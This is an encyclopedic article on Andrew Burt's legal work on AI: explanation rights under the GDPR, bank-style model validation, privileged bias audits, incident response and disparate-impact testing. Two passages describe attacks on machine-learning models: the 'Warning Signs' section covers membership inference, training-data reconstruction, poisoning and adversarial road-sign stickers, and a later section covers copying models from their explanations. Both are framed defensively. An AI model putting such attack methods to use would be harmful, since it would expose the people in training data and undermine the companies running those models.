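# Andrew Burt on legal liability, privileged audits and red teaming of AI systems

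## From cybersecurity policy to governing machine learning, 2017–2020

Andrew Burt is an American lawyer who works on the legal risks of artificial intelligence, especially machine learning, in which software derives its rules from data rather than from a programmer. His central argument is that liability (legal responsibility for harm, enforced by lawsuits, fines or regulators' orders) is the main obstacle to using AI, and that lawyers and data scientists should therefore test AI systems together. He also sells such testing, first through the law firm BNH.AI, later Luminos.Law, and now through the testing company Luminos.AI. The ideas behind both firms came from his earlier work on privacy, information security and the management of statistical models.

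Burt came to the subject from government, where he was special adviser for policy to the head of the FBI's Cyber Division. According to Regulation Innovation's profile *Andrew Burt*, he was lead author of the bureau's after-action report on the 2014 attack on Sony. He then spent six years at Immuta, a company that sells software controlling who inside an organisation may use which data, first as chief privacy officer and later as chief legal officer. There, according to ZwillGen's *Andrew Burt*, he founded a "legal engineering" team of lawyers who automated compliance. Immuta described the work as finding out which legal requirements for data can be represented in software, and building tools that let lawyers turn those requirements into code. For example, a hospital's rule that analysts may see patient records only without names becomes a setting that the software applies to every query.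 This works well for rules about who may see what, but it does not settle what a model may do with the data once it has them, a problem that much of Burt's writing from 2017 onwards addresses.

### Explaining automated decisions under the GDPR

One early piece dealt with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, which took effect in May 2018. Articles 13 to 15 require an organisation that makes automated decisions about people to give them "meaningful information about the logic involved", along with the significance and likely consequences of the processing. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to fully automated decisions that affect them legally or in a similarly serious way. Exceptions include cases where a contract requires the automated decision or the person has consented to it, but in those two cases the person can still demand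 human intervention and contest the outcome. A right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached" appears only in Recital 71, part of the preamble, which guides interpretation but is not legally binding.

Some scholars inferred from this placement that the drafters had not meant to create a right to explanation. Burt disagreed in an article for the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, published less than a year before the law took effect. He accepted that information about a system's logic differs from an explanation of one decision, but he thought the difference was one of degree. Reading Articles 13 to 15 together with Articles 21 and 22, he argued that people need the information to decide whether to opt out, so the law requires at least enough for them to make that choice intelligently. Because explaining a single output of a complex model can be extremely hard, he took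 the recital to recommend such explanations as a further step, without requiring them. That part of the argument is weak, since the difficulty of a task is little evidence of whether the law requires it. His practical advice has held up better. He advised privacy officers to find out what kind of model is in use, what data trained it, and what a false positive or false negative would mean for the person affected, and then to write the explanation around what someone deciding whether to opt out would want to know.

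The academic dispute was about whether an organisation can explain a system meaningfully without explaining its individual decisions. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi, in *Why a right to explanation of automated decision-making does not exist* (2017), thought it can. In their example, a credit-scoring provider can tell an applicant before a decision which types of data count and what the score is for. Afterwards it could also tell her which of her own data counted and with what weight. They held that the GDPR guarantees only the general account, which they called a "right to be informed", and noted that an earlier draft had included a right to have specific decisions explained, but the binding text left it out.

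Selbst and Powles, in *Meaningful information and the right to explanation* (2017), replied that the distinction does not hold. A trained model is generally deterministic, meaning that the same inputs give the same output, so anyone with a complete account of the model and the applicant's data can also explain the decision about her. They located the right in Articles 13 to 15 themselves and proposed a functional test, under which the information must enable a person without technical training to act on it, for example by contesting the decision or judging whether she has a discrimination claim. The determinism argument is limited because the GDPR does not require a complete account of the system, and Selbst and Powles conceded that many machine-learning systems are hard to explain at either level. Edwards and Veale, in *Enslaving the Algorithm* (2018), doubted the remedy more than this reading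 of the GDPR. They argued that individual rights in privacy law have historically placed an unreasonable burden on the average person.

The Court of Justice of the European Union settled the main point in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile operator had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her credit as insufficient. The company told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", and the Vienna court handling her case thought that the information she received suggested, if anything, that she was creditworthy. The EU judges held that Article 15 gives her "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the mechanism works and the result it produced for her. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step satisfies that right. She must be able to understand which of her data the company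 used and how, and the judges suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. According to the EU court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a company that claims trade secrecy must show the disputed material to a regulator or court, which then weighs the competing interests.

Burt was right that the binding text requires more than the sceptics thought, and his advice to write for the affected person fits the judgment well. But he had treated explanations of individual decisions as optional, and the court held that they are mandatory. The court also linked the right to an explanation mainly to contesting a decision already made, whereas Burt had linked it to opting out.

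### Three lines of defence for a model

An explanation helps a person whom a model has turned down, but a company that does not fully understand its own model needs other help. *Beyond Explainability* (2018), a short guide by Burt, Shirrell and colleagues from Immuta and the Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit, addresses that need, beginning with the choice of model. More accurate models are often harder to explain, so developers who want maximum accuracy may give up explainability without noticing. Burt and his colleagues advise making this choice deliberately and recording the reasons, with both a legal and a technical analysis. Developers can also split a decision into parts and use opaque models only where accuracy matters most.

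The scrutiny a model needs depends on its "materiality". In 2018 Burt and his co-authors used this term for the model's significance to the organisation, its users and third parties. An organisation can accept more unknown risk in a film recommender than in a model that affects patients' health. Burt's later work defines materiality more precisely, as the impact of a model error multiplied by the probability that it occurs.

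They then distributed the work among five roles. Data owners look after the data, data scientists build and maintain the model, and domain experts know the business problem. Validators check the technical work, and governance personnel check the legal risk. These people form three "lines of defence", a structure that Burt and colleagues took from auditing and bank supervision:

- The first line, made up of data owners and data scientists, documents, builds and tests the model.
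- The second, made up of validators and lawyers, reviews the data, assumptions and methods.
- The third audits the model periodically once it is in use, at least every six months.

Data scientists who validate one project should help build others, so that expertise spreads. A senior review board should design this process but let the people who carry it out approve individual models, because a board that must approve everything slows production.

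In a hypothetical example, a bank wants to predict which loan applicants will default within two years. Its data owners record where the income and repayment figures come from and how complete they are. The data scientists write down the model's objective and assumptions, and the lawyers name outcomes that would create liability, such as refusing applicants of one race disproportionately often. The team compares a simple scorecard that any loan officer can read with a complex model that catches, say, five more defaulters in every hundred. If the team picks the complex model, it records what the bank gains and what the bank can no longer explain.

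The file then goes to validators who did not build the model. They take a set of applications, change only the postcode, and run them again. If many decisions change, the model depends heavily on postcode, which may be a proxy for race. The validators also retrain the model without postcodes. If accuracy barely changes, the bank can drop them. If it falls sharply, the lawyers must consider whether the bank could defend using them, because lenders have traditionally tested for disparate impact, in which a neutral practice disadvantages a legally protected group, whatever the intent.

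Once the model is running, software compares incoming applications with the training data. If a recession pushes incomes well below anything in the training set, the system alerts the data owner and the data scientists and records the alert. It also monitors the model's outputs for changes such as a sudden shift in the approval rate. At the six-month audit, the reviewers read these records and ask who responded and how. They also look for feedback loops, in which the model's decisions shape the data that later retrain it, because the bank learns only whether the people it approved repaid. If the problems are serious, the reviewers need the authority to withdraw the model. Everyone involved should already know how to withdraw it and what replaces it (here, the old scorecard), and the loan officers should promptly hear the reason.

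Burt and colleagues wrote that nobody can ever certify a model in use as free from risk. They drew on experience in banking and offered no measurements of whether the three lines reduce errors or lawsuits elsewhere. They saw one practical weakness, "expertise territorialism", where specialists attend only to their own part, and proposed mixing job functions within each line. They also wanted all test records open to everyone in the three lines, partly as proof that the company had tried to avoid harm. This is in tension with Burt's later advice to run such tests under legal privilege, the US protection that lets a client withhold certain confidential legal communications and material prepared for litigation.

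### What became of the banking guidance

The main American source for this scheme was SR 11-7, a letter that the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, issued in April 2011. It covered model risk management, the banking practice of documenting, independently validating and monitoring models. In it, the Federal Reserve asked for "effective challenge" by people separate from those who had built the model.

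On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other bank regulators replaced SR 11-7 with the *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The new guidance keeps much of the substance, including validation, monitoring, an inventory of models and effective challenge by experts independent enough to stay objective. However, the regulators state that it is not enforceable and that they will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, although they may still act on unsafe practices or violations of law. They also say that the quality of validation depends on the rigour of the review and not on how a bank arranges its departments, which gives less support to a fixed three-line structure. Materiality now combines a model's exposure, meaning its weight in the bank's business decisions, with its purpose. This is narrower than the definition in *Beyond Explainability*, which counted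 effects on individuals and third parties.

The guidance also leaves out generative AI, which produces text or images, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks with some autonomy. It would still cover the hypothetical loan model, but not a chatbot that discusses loans with applicants. The OCC, which supervises national banks, announced in its own bulletin, *Model Risk Management* (2026), that the regulators planned to ask for information about banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI. The banking practice on which Burt based his 2018 framework therefore continues, but SR 11-7 is no longer current authority for it.

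### Planning for failure

Monitoring a model and preparing to withdraw it both assume that some failures will get through. In *Flat Light* (2018), Burt and the computer-security specialist Dan Geer argued that the same assumption should apply to information security as a whole. The title refers to the condition in which pilots lose all visual references and cannot tell whether they are climbing or descending. Burt and Geer thought security professionals were in a similar position. They cited a survey of more than 600 US organisations that received an average of 17,000 malware alerts a week and investigated 4 per cent of them, or about 680.

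They listed ten changes that had made the old landmarks unreliable. Several concern treating cyberspace as a physical place. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, the main US hacking law, punishes unauthorised access much as trespass law punishes crossing a boundary, yet a cloud provider may store parts of one email in several countries. Consent had weakened too, because nobody can foresee what their data will reveal when combined with other data. A network becomes critical infrastructure once enough people depend on it, often before any government has listed it as such.

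The change most relevant to Burt's later work was that Burt and Geer wanted security engineers to focus on shortening the time to repair, rather than on lengthening the average time between failures. Both approaches help keep a service running. If a system fails every 1,000 hours and takes ten hours to fix, halving the repair time improves its availability as much as doubling the time between failures. This reasoning applies less well to leaks, because nobody can make a disclosed medical record secret again. Burt and Geer responded by ranking integrity, which they treated as knowing which data one can still trust after a failure, above confidentiality. This makes sense for machine learning, where corrupted training data produce a corrupted model, but it does little for people whose records have already leaked.

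Burt and Geer's best-supported proposal is to regulate how data are used throughout their life instead of relying on limits at collection, which follows directly from the problem with consent. They would also require every internet-connected device either to accept security updates or to have a fixed end of life, and would preserve offline alternatives such as cash, both for resilience and on principle. They would base computer-crime law on intent, protecting researchers who look for flaws in good faith but not sellers of hacking tools, although researchers would have to prove their intent. They would have organisations share more security data, using mathematical techniques to protect the people the data describe. Their most contestable proposal is formal digital identity. They admitted the danger to anonymity and free speech, but argued that companies can already identify almost anyone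 online, so society bears the drawbacks without the benefits. Society may already bear those drawbacks, but an official system could still add to them.

### Attacks that need no break-in

Another of the ten changes was that privacy and security were becoming one field. Lawyers had long handled privacy by writing policies, while technicians handled security by defending networks against attackers. Burt and Geer saw both as the task of controlling how others use data after it has left one's hands, and they noted that the GDPR already combined privacy and security duties. *Warning Signs* (Stalla-Bourdillon, Leong and colleagues, 2019), which Burt co-wrote, showed how machine learning pushes the two fields together in practice.

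They divided the harms into two groups. Informational harms are leaks, in which an outsider who studies a model's outputs may be able to work out whether a particular person's data helped to train it, reconstruct some of the training data, or copy the model itself. If everyone in the training set had a certain disease, learning that someone was in it reveals that person's diagnosis. Behavioural harms occur when an attacker manipulates the model, either by planting misleading examples in the training data or by giving the finished model an input designed to make it err. In one published experiment, researchers got a classifier to misread road signs by putting small stickers on them.

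Traditional protection focuses on access because it assumes that harm begins when somebody gets into a database or network without permission. A trained model weakens that assumption because it can retain traces of its training data. Somebody who has never had access to the database can sometimes recover part of its contents by using the model as any customer might. This is both a security failure and a privacy violation, so a company that assigns the two problems to separate teams may find that neither team understands the whole problem.

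Access control is no longer enough, but it remains necessary. Stalla-Bourdillon and colleagues acknowledged that many of these attacks still require access to a model's outputs, and they counted limits on that access among the simplest and most effective defences. Two of the four authors, Burt included, worked for a company that sells access controls, so the advice suited their employer, but it also follows from how the attacks work. The paper's other measures include adding carefully measured noise to training data, keeping data in separate stores during training, monitoring the model in use, and red teaming, which means deliberately attacking a system to find harmful behaviour before others do.

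*Warning Signs* raises two problems that bear on Burt's earlier work. The transparency he had discussed under the GDPR creates a security risk, because researchers have used a model's explanations to reconstruct the model. Protecting the people in the training data also does not protect everyone else. Stalla-Bourdillon and colleagues pointed to a model that detects anxiety and depression in children from their voices. Once such a model exists, any child's recorded speech may reveal a diagnosis, even if that child was not in the study.

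Burt took this thinking furthest in *Nowhere to Hide* (2020), an essay for Yale Law School's Information Society Project with sections headed "Privacy is Dead" and "Trust is Dead". But in an interview on the CyberWire podcast episode *The intersection of law, technology and risk* (2021), he called himself optimistic, because societies can still choose to adopt digital technology more slowly to give themselves time to understand it.

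## Liability, privileged audits and incident response, 2019–2022

In March 2020, while still chief legal officer at Immuta, Burt launched BNH.AI with the data scientist Patrick Hall. The law firm, whose name abbreviates "Burt and Hall", worked only on AI and analytics. According to The Global Legal Post's *Immuta chief legal officer co-launches Washington DC-based AI legal boutique*, Immuta incubated the firm, with Burt as managing partner and Hall as principal scientist. Hall, who specialised in making models explainable, kept his job as a product director at the software company H2O.ai.

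Burt told VentureBeat that "traditional legal expertise on its own is not sufficient" for managing the risks of AI. A data scientist can measure how often a model wrongly turns people down, for example, but may not know which of those errors break the law, while a lawyer may not know what to measure. The two professions also work differently. In *Why this law firm only works on artificial intelligence*, Vanian (2021) reported Hall's remark that lawyers feel they have achieved something if they sit in a room and talk, whereas data scientists feel they have wasted their time if nobody writes code.

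Burt and Hall could be partners because their firm was in Washington, D.C. American professional rules generally bar non-lawyers from owning part of a law firm, to keep outsiders from influencing its legal advice. D.C.'s Rule 5.4(b) makes an exception, and Burt said in 2020 that the city was the only place in the country where lawyers and non-lawyers could run a firm together. Elsewhere, the lawyers would have had to hire Hall, a non-lawyer, as an employee or outside expert.

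Burt sorted the liabilities of AI into fairness, privacy and security, and thought that a company that could not interpret its model would struggle to detect any of them. In BigDATAwire's *New Law Firm Tackles AI Liability* (2020), he predicted class actions that would end in settlements. He considered liability the biggest barrier to AI, but he based this on his own experience with companies, and his new law firm stood to gain from that conclusion. He said most of the firm's early clients came before any lawsuit, to learn what could go wrong or how to stop what was already going wrong.

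### Why lawyers should direct the testing

A company that looks for faults in its models will probably find some, and its staff will write them down. If somebody later sues in the United States, the plaintiff can demand relevant documents. A memo showing that a lender knew its model rejected older applicants unusually often would greatly help the plaintiff. What a company knew can also increase the damages it owes if it loses. Judge Stein (2026) notes in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation* that under US copyright law a court can award up to $150,000 per work for wilful infringement but can limit damages to $200 per infringement after a successful good-faith defence. Testing may therefore leave a company in a worse legal position than not testing. Burt proposes having lawyers direct the testing so that legal privilege covers the results.

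In *What to Do When AI Fails* (O'Reilly, 2020), Burt and Hall connected this answer to what they called the "AI transparency paradox", the idea that all data create new risks. This presumably includes the data a company produces by examining its own models. They cited the paradox as a reason to involve lawyers and privilege in data science, and noted that privilege was already central to the response to cyberattacks.

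*Warning Signs* noted that explanations can also help outsiders copy a model. In *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations*, Milli, Schmidt and colleagues (2018) measured how much explanations help when they show how strongly each part of an input affects the output. One such explanation can be enough to copy a simple model. Suppose a lender's score is three points for every $1,000 of income minus two points for every $1,000 of debt. An applicant who is told how much an extra $1,000 of each would change her score has learned the whole formula.

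More complex models took longer to copy. Milli and colleagues trained a copy of a small network that reads handwritten digits, and it reached 95 per cent accuracy after 10 queries that returned explanations, compared with 1,000 that returned only predictions. For two larger image classifiers, explanations cut the number of queries only about tenfold. The experiments also assumed that a company gives out detailed mathematical explanations on request, which few loan applicants would ever receive. *Model Reconstruction Using Counterfactual Explanations* (2024) covers a more familiar kind of explanation, which tells people what change to their data would have altered the decision. EU judges suggested a similar kind in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. Each such explanation can help an outsider locate the boundary between approval and refusal.

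This research supports the general claim that transparency has drawbacks, but it adds little support to the case for privilege. Privilege governs what a company must hand over in legal proceedings and does not stop a customer from copying a model by querying it. The case for putting lawyers in charge of testing therefore depends on the risk that an opponent in court will obtain the test records.

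### What privilege covers

US law offers two protections, which Rakoff (2026) set out in *United States v. Heppner*. Attorney–client privilege covers communications between a client and a lawyer if both keep them confidential and their purpose is to obtain or provide legal advice. Work product protection covers material that a lawyer, or somebody acting for the lawyer, prepares in anticipation of litigation, but a court can override it if the other side shows sufficient need. Most model audits take place before anyone has complained, when litigation is only a possibility, so they must rely mainly on attorney–client privilege.

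Neither protection extends to the underlying facts. A lawyer's memo about a model that rejects older applicants may stay confidential, but a plaintiff can still request the application records and count the rejections. A company also cannot make an ordinary business report privileged by sending it through a lawyer. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia applied this rule against Capital One, an American bank, in *In re Capital One Consumer Data Security Breach Litigation* in June 2020. That year, Burt and Hall cited cybersecurity practice in support of privilege.

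Capital One already had an incident-response contract with the security company Mandiant when it discovered a data breach in July 2019. The bank then retained the law firm Debevoise & Plimpton, and a new agreement put Mandiant under the lawyers' direction. The agreement otherwise covered the same services as the earlier contract, and the bank first paid for them from a retainer it had labelled "business critical". Mandiant's report went to the law firm and then to the board, regulators, an outside auditor and dozens of employees. The court accepted that litigation was likely when Mandiant began work, but it ordered the bank to hand over the report because the bank had not shown that Mandiant would have written a substantially different one without the lawyers.

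That case concerned only work product. In *Wengui v. Clark Hill*, a court denied both work-product protection and attorney-client privilege to a security firm's report because the firm had produced it mainly for business reasons, according to Law360's *Privilege Lessons From Clark Hill Cybersecurity Doc Ruling*. Both decisions create a difficulty for Burt, who in 2018 had recommended audits every six months. Routine audits look like business records, so the more closely a company follows his advice, the harder it will be to argue that the audits exist to obtain legal advice.

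A May 2026 ruling in *Mobley v. Workday* showed how a company can protect its bias tests from disclosure. Job applicants who allege that Workday's hiring software discriminated against them had asked for the data, code and results from the company's tests. Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* that Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler refused. Workday had stated that its lawyers selected and organised the test data, that the purpose was legal advice, and that it had not submitted the data to any regulator. Beeler treated this as more than lawyers simply directing the tests. According to Houston Harbaugh's *The Black Box Stays Partially Closed*, she relied on an earlier decision that raw data are not privileged but that a lawyer's choices about what to compile and how to analyse it can be. The district judge left her ruling in place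 on 24 June 2026.

The decision strongly supports Burt's advice, but only for companies whose lawyers help design the tests. It is a procedural ruling that does not bind other courts, and both accounts of it come from law firms that advise employers. It also shows that the rule about facts may do little to help a plaintiff in practice. The plaintiffs could in principle have run their own tests on the raw applications, but Beeler found they had not shown that Workday controlled its customers' data. Some of those customers had already told the plaintiffs to ask Workday. She did order Workday to produce documents on its own workforce that it had prepared for federal regulators, because Workday uses the same tools in its hiring.

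A company can also lose privilege by relying on the protected material. If it tells a court that a confidential audit proves it acted responsibly, the other side can normally ask to see the audit. In the copyright litigation against OpenAI, a magistrate judge found in November 2025 that the company had waived privilege over some communications with its lawyers, partly because it denied infringing copyright wilfully. Stein set that finding aside in February 2026. He held that a defendant can deny wilfulness without waiving privilege, but cannot argue that it believed in good faith that its conduct was lawful and still withhold its lawyers' advice. OpenAI had given up the good-faith defence. Workday kept its protection even though a public "AI Fact Sheet" mentioned that it tests for bias, partly because it had not relied on its test results in court.

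Burt's proposal therefore has a drawback that he and Hall did not discuss in 2020. A company that keeps an audit secret cannot also follow the recommendation in *Beyond Explainability* to use it as proof of its care. Houston Harbaugh advises clients to keep tests for legal advice separate from tests for regulators, which preserves both options but means paying for two sets of tests.

People can also lose protection by using AI tools. Bradley Heppner, a company executive facing fraud charges, used Anthropic's chatbot Claude to write 31 documents about his defence and later gave them to his lawyers. Rakoff held in February 2026 that neither protection applied, because Claude is not a lawyer, Anthropic's privacy policy allowed it to disclose what users typed, and Heppner had acted without instructions from his lawyers. Any privileged information he typed in had also lost its protection. Rakoff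 left open whether the result would differ if a lawyer had directed the work, because Claude might then resemble an expert assisting that lawyer. The law is unsettled. ComplexDiscovery's *When the agent becomes a witness* (2026) contrasts the decision with *Warner v. Gilbarco*, in which another court reached the opposite result. The two rulings came a week apart. Until higher courts decide, an auditor who pastes confidential findings into a public chatbot risks making them available to an opponent.

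### The cost of secrecy

Where privilege does hold, regulators and the people a model affects may never learn what its maker knew. The main evidence on how this affects safety comes from cybersecurity. *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity*, a 2023 study by Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, examined how lawyers' efforts to protect confidentiality affect security work. According to the FAIR Institute's *Academic Study Uncovers How Legal Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity*, the researchers interviewed lawyers and people working in security, risk and insurance. Lawyers told them that they tried to prevent risk assessments that showed glaring weaknesses, for example with red labels. This is worse than secrecy alone, because a report without its warnings is also less useful to the engineers who must fix the system.

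The usual reply is that a company without protection may not test at all, which would leave the public no better informed and the system less safe. For this reason, some lawyers have proposed a separate privilege for preventive security work. Companies do have this incentive to avoid testing, but nobody has shown how many would stop, and many have other reasons to continue, such as customers' demands or laws that require published bias audits. Schwarcz and colleagues proposed a compromise that would protect the response to an attack but require the company to disclose specific forensic evidence and analysis. A similar rule for AI could make a company disclose its model's error rates for different groups while keeping its lawyers' assessment of them confidential. This seems better than Burt's approach on its own, because the public would get the facts and the company could still get frank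 advice.

### When a model fails

Privilege was only one part of Burt and Hall's advice in O'Reilly's article, which mainly concerned incident response, meaning what an organisation does when its system goes wrong. They counted at least 1,200 reports of AI incidents in public and research databases, and gave three reasons why AI needs its own plans:

- Models decay. The world drifts away from the training data, so a model can become less accurate even if nobody touches its code. Burt and Hall were writing early in the COVID-19 pandemic, when much past data had suddenly stopped resembling the present.
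- AI systems are usually more complex than other software, so investigators may struggle to find out what went wrong.
- Machine learning deals in probabilities. A wrong answer from ordinary software is usually a bug, whereas every predictive model gives some wrong answers even when it works as designed.

Burt and Hall acknowledged that other large software systems may share these features to a lesser degree. But they went too far in writing that incidents in standard software generally require an attacker. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disrupted airlines and banks around the world without any attack. Their third reason is the strongest, because it means a company cannot wait for a defect before it starts planning.

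Burt and Hall defined an AI incident as any behaviour by a model "with the potential to cause harm, expected or not". This includes an attacker stealing data through a model as well as an ordinary wrong prediction. They described their definition as aligned with one from other researchers, but theirs is wider, because the other covered only undesired or unexpected behaviour. Under Burt and Hall's definition, a hospital has an incident each time its model misses a tumour, even if the hospital expected that error rate. This makes it harder for a company to dismiss a known harm as normal, but a team that treated every error as an emergency would soon be overwhelmed.

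Burt and Hall therefore ranked incidents by materiality (impact times probability) and by preparedness, meaning how far the organisation had anticipated and reduced the harm. Their example was a model that detects malignant tumours in medical images. Suppose a hospital scans 10,000 patients a year, 100 of them have tumours, and the model misses 10. If nobody else looks at the scans, those 10 patients go undiagnosed. If a radiologist checks every scan the model has cleared and catches 80 per cent of the missed tumours, only two go undiagnosed. The model makes as many errors as before, but the average harm per error falls to a fifth, and so does materiality.

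| Illustrative case, per 10,000 scans | Tumours the model misses | Undiagnosed without review | Undiagnosed with review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model performs as tested | 10 | 10 | 2 |
| Model decays | 30 | 30 | 6 |
| Half the missed tumours are a rare type that radiologists catch 40 per cent of the time | 10 | 10 | 4 |

The last case reflects a real problem that Burt and Hall mentioned, in which a tumour model performed well overall but consistently missed a rare and aggressive cancer. Review helps less when the radiologist and the model find the same tumours difficult, and the average error rate doesn't show this. Review also takes a lot of work. If the model raises false alarms for 5 per cent of healthy patients, the radiologist must still read 9,415 cleared scans to find eight more tumours. Burt and Hall counted the radiologist both as preparation and as a reason for lower materiality,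 so the two factors overlap and are better used as prompts for judgement than as separate scores.

For organisations getting started, they recommended a written plan that names who responds and how, and an up-to-date inventory of AI systems. They also recommended monitoring for unusual behaviour, red teaming, and models whose decisions people can interpret. They said documentation should describe a system's normal behaviour and what shutting it down would cost the business. They asked organisations to report incidents publicly where feasible so that others could learn, but admitted that liability might make this difficult. Privilege adds to the difficulty, because a company that publishes its lawyers' analysis of an incident will normally lose privilege over that analysis.

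### Containing the damage

Burt later organised the work into six phases taken from traditional incident response. Gradient Flow's *AI Incident Response*, based on a 2024 conversation with him, lists them as preparation, identification, containment, eradication, recovery and lessons learned. In the tumour example, the hospital would first set a threshold, such as more than 15 missed tumours per 10,000 scans, and choose a team of doctors, data scientists and lawyers. Follow-up tests would then show that the model had crossed the threshold. The team would limit the harm, find and fix the cause, test the repaired model before returning it to use, and revise its plan.

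Burt emphasised containment most, because diagnosing and repairing a complex model can take weeks or months. His options include temporarily changing the model's behaviour, returning to a backup version and switching off some functions. Suppose the hospital has no regular review, scans 200 patients a week, two of whom have tumours, and needs ten weeks to repair the decayed model. If it does nothing in the meantime, the model will miss about six tumours. If it has already arranged for radiologists to step in, and they again catch 80 per cent of the missed tumours, about one will go undetected.

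The right containment measure depends on the cause. A backup version helps if a recent update broke the model, but it may not fix decay, because the older model would face the same changed patients or scanners. The team also needs the authority to act. IAPP's *AI incident response plans* recommends deciding in advance who can pause a system and checking whether anyone has practised the plan. Containment can't start until somebody notices the problem. Gradient Flow reports that many companies rely heavily on social media to discover incidents, which would not work for the hospital, since a patient with a missed tumour may not find out for months.

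The final phase raises the question of privilege again, because to learn from an incident, the hospital must write down what went wrong and show it to the doctors and engineers who can prevent a repeat. If the hospital would have written the same report without any prospect of a lawsuit, a court that follows the Capital One decision is unlikely to treat the report as work product.

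## Discrimination law, standards and regulation, 2020–2026

Lawyers need to know what the law counts as discrimination before they can direct a test for bias. Burt argues that existing US law already supplies usable tests, because courts and regulators have spent decades measuring unequal outcomes in hiring, lending and housing. His firm, BNH.AI, made a similar point in IAPP's *Practical considerations for bias audits under NYC Local Law 144*, rejecting the idea that companies use AI in a "legal no man's land".

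US law recognises two main kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating somebody less favourably than people in a similar position because of a protected characteristic, such as race or sex. An employer would commit it by instructing its software to mark women down. Disparate impact is the unequal effect of a neutral practice, and it requires no intent. For example, software that prefers applicants without career breaks may reject more women than men even though nobody told it to consider sex. Not having to prove intent helps plaintiffs when nobody can say exactly why a model prefers one applicant to another. For this reason, Brookings' *The legal doctrine that will be key to preventing AI discrimination* recommends that policymakers put disparate-impact liability at the top of their list of protections. Openness is not a defence, since a company can be transparent and obtain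 consent and still produce a skewed outcome, as Becker's *How to manage the gap between enterprise AI use and AI regulation* (2026) points out.

### The impact ratio and its limits

The simplest measure of disparate impact is the impact ratio, which divides one group's selection rate by the rate of the group selected most often. If an employer selects 30 per cent of women and 50 per cent of men, the ratio is 0.3 divided by 0.5, or 0.6. *Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence* (Schwartz, Vassilev and colleagues, 2022) explains that federal guidelines on employee selection treat a ratio below four-fifths (0.8) as evidence of adverse impact. Burt and Hall co-wrote this publication from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency.

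The ratio is easy to calculate, but it leaves out a good deal, as these invented cases show.

| Women selected | Men selected | Impact ratio | What the ratio leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 0.60 | Chance could easily explain the gap |
| 300 of 1,000 | 500 of 1,000 | 0.60 | Chance almost certainly does not explain the gap |
| 48,000 of 100,000 | 50,000 of 100,000 | 0.96 | The gap is small, but chance is a very unlikely explanation |
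| 980 of 1,000 | 990 of 1,000 | 0.99 | The employer rejects women twice as often as men |

Courts also look at statistical significance, or how unlikely a gap between groups would be by chance alone. Cases are harder when the gap is statistically significant but may be too small to matter much. Schwartz and colleagues report that federal appeals courts disagree on whether a plaintiff must also show practical significance, so the same result could support a claim in one part of the country and fail in another.

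A good ratio can also hide harm to people who belong to two groups at once. Suppose a tool accepts 60 per cent of white women and Black men but only 40 per cent of white men and Black women, with equal numbers in each group. The overall rate is then 50 per cent for men, women, Black applicants and white applicants, so the ratios for sex and race are both 1. Across the four smaller groups, the ratio of the lowest rate to the highest is 0.67.

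The Americans with Disabilities Act protects individuals whom an assessment screens out of a job opportunity because of a disability. A timed video interview might screen out an applicant with a speech impairment even if disabled applicants as a group score as well as everybody else. Schwartz and colleagues warn that group comparisons can miss such cases, and that employers who close the gap between groups must still provide reasonable accommodation.

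A low ratio does not decide a lawsuit either. Brookings' *Fairness in algorithmic decision making* describes three stages. The plaintiff first shows that a practice causes disproportionate harm, and the defendant must then show that it serves a legitimate business purpose. If the defendant succeeds, the plaintiff can still win by showing that a less discriminatory alternative would serve that purpose. In the example above, the employer might prove that its test predicts job performance, and the rejected women might reply that another test predicts it equally well with a ratio of 0.9. The ratio also compares only groups of applicants, so it does not show whether the software is less biased than the recruiters it replaced. Kelley and Rogers (2025), in *The Sound and Fury of Regulating AI in the Workplace*, note that well-designed tools can reduce human bias. An employer can show such a reduction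 only if it measures its old process too.

Burt's claim therefore holds up reasonably well for hiring, lending and housing, where a data scientist can run these tests today. But Schwartz and colleagues acknowledge that regulators and courts have no uniform way to measure unlawful bias. Burt called US law on AI "the Wild West" in BigDATAwire's *NIST Puts AI Risk Management on the Map with New Framework* (2023), and agreed that companies lacked clear legal standards. This is compatible with his claim if he means that the law forbids certain outcomes without telling companies how to check an AI system for them. A company that runs every accepted test still cannot be sure a court will find its model lawful.

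### The federal retreat from disparate impact

In April 2025 President Trump signed an executive order directing federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact liability. The Leadership Conference, a coalition of civil rights groups, argues in *When Machines Discriminate* that the order rests on serious legal errors and that the liability remains law even though the federal government has abandoned it. The second point is clearly right for employment, because Congress wrote disparate impact into the Civil Rights Act and a president cannot repeal a statute by executive order.

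States can also enforce their own rules. According to National Law Review, Illinois requires employers that use AI in hiring to tell applicants and to ensure that the AI does not cause a disparate impact, but the state does not require a formal annual audit.

The tests that Burt relies on therefore still apply, but a company is now less likely to face a federal investigation for failing them. Enforcement depends more on states and private plaintiffs. This puts less pressure on companies, because private plaintiffs need evidence, and the applicants suing Workday could not obtain the company's own bias tests. Privilege matters more to the outcome when no federal agency is investigating.

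A larger threat may come from the courts. *Developments in the Law*, a Harvard Law Review survey of AI and discrimination, reports that some people fear disparate impact has become constitutionally suspect. If the Supreme Court took that view, measuring outcomes could still be good engineering practice, but Burt could no longer present it as a test the law already provides.

### Principles and measurable duties

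Burt's preference for legal tests also explains his criticism of AI ethics. He argues that ethical principles fail unless somebody turns them into specific, measurable duties. A developer cannot tell when software has broken an employer's promise of "fairness", but both the developer and an auditor can tell when an impact ratio falls below 0.8 and must be investigated. Burt has a law firm to promote, but Munn (2022), who does not, reached a similar conclusion in *The uselessness of AI ethics*. He called the principles contested or incoherent, isolated from an industry that largely ignores ethics, and "toothless" because nothing happens to companies that break them.

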